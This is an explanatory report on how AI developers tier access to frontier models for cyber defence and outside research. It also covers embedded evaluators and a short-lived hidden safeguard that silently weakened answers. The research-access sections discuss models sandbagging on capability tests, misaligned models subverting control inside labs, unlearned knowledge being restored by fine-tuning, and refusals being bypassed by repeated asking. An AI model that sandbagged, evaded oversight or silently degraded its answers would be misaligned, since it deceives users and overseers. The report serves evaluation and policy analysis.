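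For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks applicants for evidence that outsiders can check. A penetration-testing firm can qualify with one strong piece of evidence, such as a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A company that wants its own staff to attack its systems must document its security programme and the team's skills. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

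Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. It has no target for Specialized Access because it reviews each application in depth with the US government. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait. No tier permits extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks or the mass destruction of data.

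Google has a similar policy. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that it also keeps its most cyber-capable configuration behind a separate access tier.

### Matching access to the defender

These tiers resemble differential access, a strategy researchers set out for cybersecurity in 2025. It aims to give defenders an advantage over attackers by controlling who gets which capabilities. Restricting everyone equally can instead favor attackers, because they may steal a closed model or use an open one that is nearly as good, while law-abiding defenders go without.

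The framework has three approaches. For low-risk capabilities, developers **promote access** by releasing a model widely and encouraging defenders to adopt it, perhaps with subsidies. For medium-risk capabilities, they **manage access** with identity checks and controls on particular functions. For the highest-risk capabilities, they **deny by default** and admit only a few defenders, whom they vet and monitor closely.

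A developer first assesses what the model can do and decides what it wants to protect. It then considers each defender's maturity, meaning its ability to use the model securely, and its importance to other people's security. As models become more capable, defenders need to be more mature to qualify. A large cloud company is likely to do well on both. A rural hospital is important but may have no security staff. A small company that writes security tools may protect little of its own, but its products can help thousands of other organisations.

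The general release of Fable is close to promoting access, Defense Access is a form of managed access, and Specialized Access is close to denial by default. However, Anthropic's published requirements are based more on an applicant's maturity than on its importance. Applicants for Red Team Access have to show professional credentials and secure systems, so the hospital would struggle to qualify even though an attack on it could endanger patients.

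One solution in the framework is to offer powerful testing as a service. A trusted operator keeps control of the model, attacks the hospital's network with permission and reports the weaknesses. Anthropic allows a similar arrangement, which it calls a managed service. An approved security firm uses Claude on a customer's behalf, and the customer receives finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. The hospital still has to find and pay such a firm, so a developer that takes importance seriously may need to help with the cost.

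### Who decides who gets in

Verified access gives developers power over other companies' businesses. Axios pointed out that competitive advantage in cybersecurity used to come largely from talent, data and infrastructure, but now also depends on access to models. Developers profit from the models they ration, so they have a commercial reason to favour large customers even if they try to be fair.

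In April, OpenAI wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised clear, objective criteria. Yet its current criteria for Daybreak include the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. That criterion may be sensible, but it requires OpenAI to judge which defenders matter most. Anthropic also keeps wide discretion and can narrow or withdraw a customer's access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

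Governments could make these decisions instead. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for vetting the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Officials were still developing the framework when OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, as ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported. At the administration's request, OpenAI initially offered the model only to about 20 administration-approved customers, whom it did not name.

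OpenAI accepted this as a temporary step but said such a process should not become "the long-term default". It said Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold. OpenAI admitted that there might be unforeseen risks, especially if someone combined Sol with other tools. The company later made Sol one of its ordinary models.

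OpenAI had good reason to object. A security firm left off the list could not see who was on it, and the framework behind the list was unfinished. The government still has a legitimate role, because it may know about threats that a developer does not, and it has no sales target. These advantages matter most for a few very dangerous capabilities, such as attacking power grids, and are a weaker reason for officials to approve every early customer of a general-purpose model.

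The government has since helped set up the life sciences programme, and it works with Anthropic on Specialized Access. When Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.1 in September, only American organisations could use it, and Anthropic was coordinating with the government on admitting others.

Toh and Jain propose tiers run by a regulator, which would put more of this process under public rules. They compare three ways of assigning a system to a tier. Developers can do it themselves, which is quick but lacks independent verification. Legislators can set thresholds, which have authority but are imprecise and slow to change. They prefer the third, in which an independent evaluation body checks a developer's evidence and certifies the result.

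Under this scheme, a system's most worrying feature would decide its tier. Suppose a company sells a programming tutor that can also act on outside systems for long periods without supervision. Its educational purpose points to the lowest tier, but its autonomy points towards the highest, so the higher tier applies. The regulator can also restrict the tutor further until the developer shows that it is safe.

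An independent body would have less reason to favour a developer's best customers, and rejected applicants might have somewhere to appeal. But the proposal fits poorly with developers' current practice of serving one model under several permissions. Fable 5.2 is a frontier model, and the highest tier is for vetted organisations and purposes, so ordinary users could lose access to it, even for routine work such as spreadsheets, if regulators classified the underlying model. Regulators would need to classify each combination of model and safeguards, and review the classification whenever a developer changed the safeguards.

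### Small, foreign and independent defenders

Small firms can find the entry requirements hard to meet. A penetration-testing company without a recognised accreditation or similar proof can still apply for Red Team Access, but Anthropic requires it to have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and provide evidence of recent work. A skilled consultant who works alone cannot qualify. Firms that meet these conditions must also carry out background checks and control their staff's devices and outgoing network traffic.

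When Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, foreign ones had to wait. The Cyber Verification Program now accepts national identity cards, which the United States does not issue, so it evidently considers some foreign applicants. Specialized Access may be less attractive to them because its review involves the US government. A European electricity company, for example, would have to explain in that review how it plans to attack its own grid.

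Independent researchers have had an easier time getting access for defensive work. One wrote on AppSec Santa (2026) that Claude blocked their research in the morning and Anthropic approved their application that afternoon. This is one person's experience, but Anthropic's two-day target suggests that approval for the lowest tier is meant to be quick. The main gap is access for offensive work, because neither company lets individuals apply for the tier that covers it.

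Anthropic's main reply is that many defenders need the results of a powerful model more than direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos in the background. A customer might receive suggested repairs but be unable to ask Mythos for an exploit. Anthropic also let customers on its Enterprise plan scan their own code with Mythos, and promised $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software.

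OpenAI similarly argues that its lower tier is enough for most defensive work. It has also provided free security scanning to more than 1,000 open-source projects. Both companies can therefore help people who would never pass the checks for their most permissive models, or would never think of applying.

These replies are convincing for the rural hospital, which needs its software repaired and has no use for an exploit. They are less convincing for someone whose job is to prove that a flaw is dangerous. A software maker may ignore a report from an independent researcher who cannot demonstrate an attack. The researcher could use an open-weight model instead, but would then be working with the same tools as the attackers.

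Delivering Mythos through other companies' products also gives Anthropic more influence over the security market. A vendor needs Anthropic's approval to put the model in a product, and for now Anthropic does not accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model freely. OpenAI bars ordinary Daybreak members from serving outside customers and directs them to a separate partner programme. These limits make misuse harder but give established partners an advantage over start-ups waiting for approval.

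### Stolen and misused accounts

A verified account is more valuable to a criminal than an ordinary one because the developer has already relaxed the safeguards on it. The criminal can steal the login of someone who works in cybersecurity instead of inventing a false career in the field.

Developers have responded by making accounts harder to steal. Since 1 September, OpenAI has required all individual Daybreak accounts to log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device. A criminal who tricks a researcher into revealing a password still cannot get in without the device. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also checks that API requests come from an approved internet address.

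Anthropic has concentrated on API keys, which programmers sometimes leave in files by accident. Under Defense Access, keys must currently expire within seven days, and from 15 December customers will have to use short-lived credentials instead of keys in Anthropic's developer console. The two higher tiers already require API keys to be turned off there. If a company exceeds the user limit for one of those tiers, all its workspaces lose access until it removes the extra users.

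These measures do little to stop a verified user who decides to misuse the model. A penetration tester with genuine certificates and a clean background check can still plan to rob a client. Both companies therefore keep monitoring people after admitting them, and Anthropic requires most members to let it retain records of their use. Some prohibitions may also be weaker in practice than on paper, as Helton concluded in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* after joining Anthropic's programme.

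OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its user's or developer's intentions. It advises customers to run security work in environments isolated from the open internet and sensitive systems, and to specify exactly which targets the model may interact with.

Admitting more defenders creates more accounts to steal and more people who might abuse their access. Tiers limit the damage by giving the most dangerous capabilities to the fewest users. A thief who takes over a Defense Access account should still find it hard to get Claude to develop a new exploit. A stolen Red Team account is much more dangerous. Anthropic can close the account as soon as it notices the theft, but the thief will keep any exploits that Claude has already written.

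## Research access: what outside researchers can and cannot study

Verified customers can do more with a model, but that access doesn't necessarily show them how it works. Many researchers want to study the model itself, so they may need to look inside it, change it, or question the people who trained it. A developer can allow some of these and not others.

### From questions and answers to inside access

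If a researcher suspects that a model is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities, how far she can investigate depends on her access to the model.

A researcher with "black-box" access can only send prompts and read the answers. She can count how often the model gives harmful advice or look for jailbreaks, but she cannot establish that the model lacks an ability. If it fails a biology test, it may lack the knowledge or be withholding it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer can help by supplying a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse requests, or by showing evaluators the reasoning the model writes before it answers. A researcher with an ordinary account may get neither, and request limits may leave her with too few answers for a reliable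 result.

Some developers also reveal the probability the model gave to each possible next token. If the model chose a wrong answer but rated the right one almost as likely, it probably contains some information about the subject. Probabilities also make measurements less noisy, so researchers need fewer runs. But probabilities do not show which calculations inside the model produced the answer. Developers have a reason to withhold them, because outsiders have used them to work out details of a model's size and design.

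With fine-tuning access, a researcher can train the model on a few examples and test it again. If its score jumps after very little training, it probably already had the ability. She can also study how easily training removes the model's refusals. If she does this through an API, she can see how the model's behaviour changed but not what changed inside the model.

Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal calculations, generally needs the weights. A researcher could look for a pattern of internal activity that represents being tested, suppress it and see whether the model's test score rises. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes similar work, in which the company inhibited the model's internal representations of being evaluated. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment unless Anthropic gives them access to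 that model's internals.

Even with the full weights, a researcher could not tell whether training had rewarded the model for sandbagging, or whether the developer had noticed. Answering those questions requires training records, internal documents and conversations with staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls access to records and documents "outside-the-box" and treats it as separate from access to the model's internals, since an auditor can have either without the other. In 2025, for example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report using internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Other researchers usually cannot check a study based on inside access, because they cannot see the same evidence.

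Researchers do not all use these labels the same way. Charnock and colleagues use "grey-box" access to mean a limited view of the model's internals, such as its token probabilities. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating accidents, uses the term to mean access to a deployed system's logs and instructions but none of the model's internals. A business that uses someone else's model typically has this kind of access. A regulator who arrives after an accident can typically see only inputs and outputs unless the company cooperates.

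### Whether black-box testing is enough

In 2023 Bucknall and Trager took Shevlane's idea of structured access and applied it to outside research. A developer could offer some of the tools for studying a model's internals through an API without releasing the weights. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access was not enough for a rigorous audit.

Che and colleagues (2025), cited by Charnock and colleagues, found that evaluators could attack a model more effectively with access to its internal state than with queries alone. Che and colleagues also tested models that developers had trained to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, and could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning. An auditor who had only asked these models questions might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Because the experiments used open-weight models, they show what query-only audits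 can miss, but not how much such audits have missed in any particular closed model.

Short access periods also limit what outside researchers can study. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. An evaluator with so little time has to rely mostly on tests it has already built, and may be unable to rerun one that gives a strange result.

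Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which the code does not define in detail. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

- black-box access with minimal information, for minor updates and low-risk models;
- grey-box access with substantial information, for models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones;
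- white-box access, meaning full access to the model's internals, with comprehensive information, for step changes in capability or when the release decision depends on the result.

They match the lowest level to what the code calls "best practice". On that reading, a company could satisfy the code with the kind of access that Casper and colleagues considered inadequate. The levels are more useful for describing an evaluation. A reader who knows that a model passed a four-day black-box test can judge how much to trust the result.

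### Routes for outside researchers

Downloading an open-weight model is the only form of access that needs no approval, provided the licence permits research and the researcher can get the hardware. It allows every kind of study except those that depend on the developer's own records. But the findings apply to the downloaded model, and the closed models that most worry the public may behave differently.

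The simplest way for companies to help outside researchers study closed models is to fund their use. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for a year, to researchers studying how to deploy AI responsibly and reduce its risks. Anthropic has a similar programme for work on AI safety and alignment. Applicants describe their project, and the company decides whether to support it. At Claude Fable 5's launch price, $1,000 would buy 20 million output tokens, or 20,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each, excluding the cost of prompts. That is plenty for a survey of the model's behaviour, but credits do not give researchers access to its internals.

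Developers can show more to people who work in a controlled setting. Charnock and colleagues borrow precautions from other industries, such as document rooms on the company's premises, accounts that expire automatically, and records of every file a visitor opens. These precautions matter because a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and even an honest one who works for several developers could carry ideas between them. They also take up staff time, which limits how many visitors a company can host. Software that lets outsiders run approved calculations on a model they cannot copy might eventually give more people access, but it is still slow and awkward to use at scale.

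Researchers who test a model's safeguards without an invitation have to try to break them, which the terms of service may forbid. The company could close their accounts or sue. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour", in which developers would promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety research and to protect the researchers from account suspension. The second promise matters more in practice, because developers have enforced their terms by suspending accounts, not by suing.

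The purpose of a prompt is rarely clear from its text, so a safe harbour has to depend on conduct, such as reporting the flaw and harming nobody. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* is an example of what a researcher could promise in return. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, warns developers before it publishes a security vulnerability, such as a jailbreak that works on almost any request. It treats most problems with a model's behaviour differently, because they rarely have a specific technical fix and the public has an interest in hearing about them. The policy binds only Transluce and does not protect it from action by developers.

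### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested nearly finished models shortly before release. OpenAI has arranged such tests since GPT-4. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argued that this is too late, because testing the final version would not reveal two kinds of problem. A misaligned model could do damage inside the company long before its release, and some risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of the model.

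Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can examine that information and publish their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. The company cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to remove some sensitive information. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, on narrower terms.

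METR published two reports three weeks later. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic let METR use a private version of its report to disagree publicly with the company on an important question.

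The other report shows how much a company can remove even without a veto. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it. METR also said it was unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

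OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire, each for a defined task. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can choose its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the internals of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety, though it will publish some findings.

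Two of the evaluators, Transluce and Apollo Research, have described their terms in detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), respectively. The table compares these terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Assess the risks of Anthropic's models | Review OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Find out whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice |
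| Access | Similar to an employee's | A handful of models, selected tests and records, for six weeks | Selected models, training data, records and staff, for four months |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for some sensitive information | OpenAI can request it for non-public information | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Main limit on publishing | Redactions, which METR can disclose | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | No information from staff conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |

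Transluce must also get OpenAI's approval for the staff it sends and for any extra access it wants. Its report will state what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

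The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction. Transluce will examine at least one such model, and an evaluator inside the company is most useful for these models because nobody outside can test them. If Transluce found something alarming, the committee would learn of it but the public would not. The rule on staff conversations is easier to defend, because employees may be mistaken, and they may speak more freely if their casual remarks cannot end up in a report. Apollo can also tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

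OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but it mostly protects the company when the finding is that its monitoring is poor.

In September, after Anthropic pledged to give evaluators employee-level access, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would do the same. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but praised the choice of evaluators and noted that OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily. He thought Goodfire's role looked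 more like contract work than independent assessment.

The criticism of the access is fair, though even the shortest of these assessments is far longer than the few days evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a broader assessment in early 2027, after the pilot. Irene Solaiman, who proposed the gradient of release and is now head of policy at Hugging Face, said that good evaluation depends on evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. These tests are hard to repeat because another team would need the developer's permission to run them.

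### The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

Researchers also need to know which system they are studying. At its launch in June, Claude Fable 5 used a disclosed fallback for biology and cybersecurity requests. For requests about building frontier language models, such as how to design AI chips or set up large-scale training, Anthropic instead had Fable give worse answers without telling the user.

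*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original 319-page system card, in which Anthropic disclosed that it might make the model less effective without telling the user. It might do this by altering the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity or using a small amount of extra training. Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that the hidden safeguards would stop those most willing to break the ban.

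Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic, up to 30% of their requests could have received a deliberately weakened answer. The true share may have been much lower, since organisations that build AI probably send more requests than most.

Researchers objected for several reasons. Willison disliked a model silently corrupting its answers to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote that he could no longer trust the best model in the world for his own work (*Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Interconnects). He asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier, as it did for biology, and suspected that the company was protecting its lead. Jeremy Howard, who had written about the GPT-2 dispute in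 2019, suggested that a company worried about AI improving itself should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it.

Lambert's objection about trust is the strongest, because it holds even if Anthropic's motives were entirely good. Someone comparing models on chip design would have recorded Fable's weakened answers as the best it could do. A programmer might have spent days searching their own work for a mistake that Anthropic had caused. Neither could have corrected for the interference without knowing when it occurred.

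Anthropic backed down within two days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation. Anthropic said a visible safeguard takes time to make robust because users can probe it for weaknesses, while it could aim a hidden one more narrowly and release it quickly, with very few false positives. It called choosing the hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests would now go to Claude Opus 4.8, as flagged biology requests already did, and users would see this every time. API customers would get a reason for the refusal. On 11 June Anthropic revised the system card to match.

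Anthropic did not lift the restriction itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the company also cited national security, because it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips. Willison and others wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. If Anthropic was right that hidden safeguards are more precise, the visible ones may block more harmless questions. Visible safeguards are still better for research, because a scientist who knows that Fable has declined can use another model or report the gap in the results.

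### Researchers nobody thought to invite

The people who objected to the hidden safeguards were outsiders who had read a public document, not Anthropic's chosen evaluators. Some of them did work that the safeguards would have disrupted. The main weakness of curated access is that a developer invites people to investigate the risks it already has in mind, and tends to choose organisations it has heard of. A linguist who might notice that a model's refusals fail in Yoruba is unlikely to be invited. Evaluators may also hesitate to publish harsh findings if they need the same company's permission for their next study.

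With open weights, a linguist can study a model without being invited, and nobody can punish her for what she finds. But criminals can also get the weights, and the developer cannot recall the weights no matter what she discovers.

For many studies this trade-off is easy. Someone developing a new interpretability method can start with an open model that poses little danger. Open weights would not help someone who wants to know whether OpenAI monitors its internal models properly. The hard cases are studies of dangerous abilities that only the most advanced closed models have. For these, a developer could widen curated access before it considers publishing the weights. It could accept open applications as well as sending invitations, give reasons when it rejects applicants, and let an outside body choose some of the researchers. The linguist could then apply, though she would still have to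 hear about the programme and persuade someone that her question was worth studying.

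## How wider access raises both benefit and misuse

Admitting one more linguist to a research programme adds some benefit and almost no risk, but opening a model to a million unvetted users can add a lot of both, because most will use it honestly and a few will use it to steal or spy. Whether wider access is worthwhile depends on how many users are malicious, how much of their misuse the deployer can stop, and how much damage they could have done without the model.

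### A simple calculation

The following calculation is an illustration. Its numbers are guesses, picked to show how the pieces fit together.

Suppose N people apply to use an AI model, and a share q of them are malicious. The deployer admits a share a of the honest applicants and a share p of the malicious ones. Each honest user gains a benefit b. Each malicious user would do harm h, but the deployer stops a share s of the misuse, and other tools would have allowed a share u of it anyway. Then:

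benefit = N × (1 − q) × a × b

added harm = N × q × p × (1 − s) × (1 − u) × h

Doubling the number of applicants doubles both results. The size of the audience therefore raises the stakes but cannot decide which tier is best.

In this example, there are a million applicants, one in a thousand is malicious, and u is 0.5. For simplicity, b and h are the same in every tier. Open access admits everyone and stops no misuse. Commercial access excludes some honest people through prices and country restrictions, but it keeps out only a few malicious applicants, since many have a VPN or a stolen card. Verified access rejects most applicants, including nearly all the malicious ones. It stops less misuse by the people it admits than commercial access does, because it relaxes their safeguards.

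| | Open | Commercial | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest applicants admitted (a) | 100% | 90% | 20% |
| Malicious applicants admitted (p) | 100% | 80% | 2% |
| Misuse stopped (s) | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| Benefit | 999,000b | 899,100b | 199,800b |
| Added harm | 500h | 80h | 5h |

Open access produces 99,900b more benefit than commercial access and 420h more harm, where b is the benefit per honest user and h is the harm per malicious user. The two are equally good when h/b is 99,900 ÷ 420, or about 238. Open access is best below that ratio, commercial access is best from there to 9,324, and verified access is best from 9,324 to about 40,000. Above about 40,000, even verified access does more harm than good, and the deployer should keep the model to itself.

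If an honest user typically gains $100, open access is best as long as a malicious one would typically do less than about $23,800 of damage. Verified access becomes best when that damage reaches about $932,000. Both thresholds depend heavily on the guesses, and would be about ten times lower if one applicant in a hundred were malicious.

The ratio also varies between uses of the same model. Help with drafting letters is rarely worth $23,800 to a criminal, but help with writing exploits might be. This is a good reason to set permissions by capability, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos, instead of choosing one tier for everything a model can do.

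### What the calculation leaves out

The harm h is an average, which hides rare users who could cause a catastrophe. Suppose 999 of the 1,000 malicious applicants would each do $1,000 of damage and the last would do $1 billion. The average is then about $1 million, the ratio is about 10,000, and verified access is best. Without that one person, the ratio is 10 and open access is clearly best. The best choice therefore depends on one applicant in a million, whom a survey of ordinary misuse would not reveal.

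The benefit b leaves out gains to people other than the user. When a programmer at Mozilla uses a model to repair the Firefox browser, everyone who browses with Firefox is safer. People whose work benefits many others are more common among verified users, because developers select for them. If the average verified user did five times as much good as the average applicant, verified access would match the total benefit of open access with a hundredth of the harm.

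In the calculation, everyone also gets the model on the same day. In practice, defenders who get it first can repair flaws before attackers know about them, so it matters who gets access first as well as how many people get it.

Benefit and harm do not always grow in proportion to the number of users. Ten people who find the same software flaw do little more good than one, while a single person who writes an exploit can share it with thousands of others. Someone also has to repair each flaw, and the number of people able to do so does not increase just because more people are looking for flaws.

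### Benefits found so far

The best-documented case of benefit from a restricted tier is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported after six weeks that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Mythos also helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

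Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and it published figures for each stage of that work.

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos flagged and rated as serious | 6,202 |
| Security firms or Anthropic had checked | 1,752 |
| Turned out to be real flaws | 1,587 |
| Turned out to be serious as well as real | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
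| Maintainers had patched | 75 |

Some of the 530 reports went to maintainers unchecked, at the maintainers' request. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Several maintainers were so short of time that they asked Anthropic to report more slowly.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Glasswing's public records almost five months after the project began. By then there were 26,153 findings of all severities, fewer than 10% of which had reached a maintainer. Anthropic's ledger listed 202 as fixed, while its dashboard listed 421. Among the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. In 18 cases, someone had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells vulnerability data and so competes for the same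 customers' attention, but anyone can check these counts against the ledger.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release.

The low number of fixes probably understates what Glasswing achieved, because the ledger appears to cover Anthropic's scans of other people's projects but not the fixes partners made to their own code. Mozilla's 271 fixes exceed the ledger's total. The criticism weakens the figure of 10,000 serious flaws more, because outsiders cannot check most of those findings and Claude tends to overrate severity.

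Companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan used a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, though Anthropic does not give their severity. Anthropic attributes the speed to companies fixing their own code without waiting for volunteers. For defence, a model's capability may therefore matter less than whether the person using it can make the repair. OpenAI has promised defenders $10 million in API credits. Its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names security firms such as Trail of Bits among the first recipients but gives no results.

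The benefits of open models are harder to total because nobody has to report them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who use their phones to diagnose disease in cassava leaves without a signal. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, reports that the best open model scores three points below the best closed model on a general index, at 60% of the price.

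The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found larger differences in cost when it compared open models with older closed models of similar ability on hacking tasks that both could always solve. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task, while GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28.

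These figures are only prices, and a study of savings would also have to count hardware, staff time and failed attempts. Counts of activity are also an incomplete measure of benefit. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) noted that developers had shared 160,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen and 140,000 from Meta's Llama, but many may have no users. Attackers pay the same 28 cents as other users, so low prices help them too.

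### Misuse found so far

Anthropic regularly publishes case studies of people misusing Claude. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Suspected state-sponsored groups, spyware companies and ordinary criminals used Claude for cyberattacks, propaganda, surveillance of dissidents and a network of fake dating apps. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, highlights an Iran-linked operation that used Claude to help target US naval forces.

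Almost all of the cases involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. The only case involving a Fable or Mythos model was an attempt at distillation. This is an encouraging sign for Fable's stricter safeguards, but the public had been using Fable for only about two months by the end of August. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable, so they do not show how common each kind of misuse is.

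Evidence about open models comes mainly from laboratory tests. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

Open-source projects often publish a repair in their code before users receive the update, and anyone who reads the repair can work out what was wrong. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that in tests by the research group Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox repairs into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A victim would only have had to click once. The repairs that projects like Glasswing prompt in open-source code can therefore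 also show attackers where to look until users install them.

It is less clear whether criminals are doing this. In October 2026, a run of critical vulnerabilities, including some in the programming platform GitLab, became known as "Black October". It led Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, to reconsider his position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He treats it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, but also sees the strain on security teams as a sign that people are rushing to patch the internet. A vulnerability can be disclosed without having been used in an attack, and the disclosures do not show which models attackers had, if any.

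Comparing the number of known misuse cases in each tier would be misleading. When someone uses Claude to plan a fraud, Anthropic has a record of the requests and may link them to other accounts. If that person runs Kimi on their own hardware instead, investigators see only the fraud and may never learn that an AI model was involved. Open models can therefore have few known abuses even if criminals use them constantly.

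Even a complete list of banned accounts would not give a value for s, because nobody knows how much misuse goes unnoticed. Tests of safeguards give a rough estimate. When OpenAI tested its models with jailbreaks that ask for forbidden cyber assistance, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In the calculation above, raising s for commercial access from 0.59 to 0.915 raises the ratio at which verified access becomes better from about 4,400 to about 24,100. Better safeguards would therefore let ordinary customers keep capabilities that otherwise need verification.

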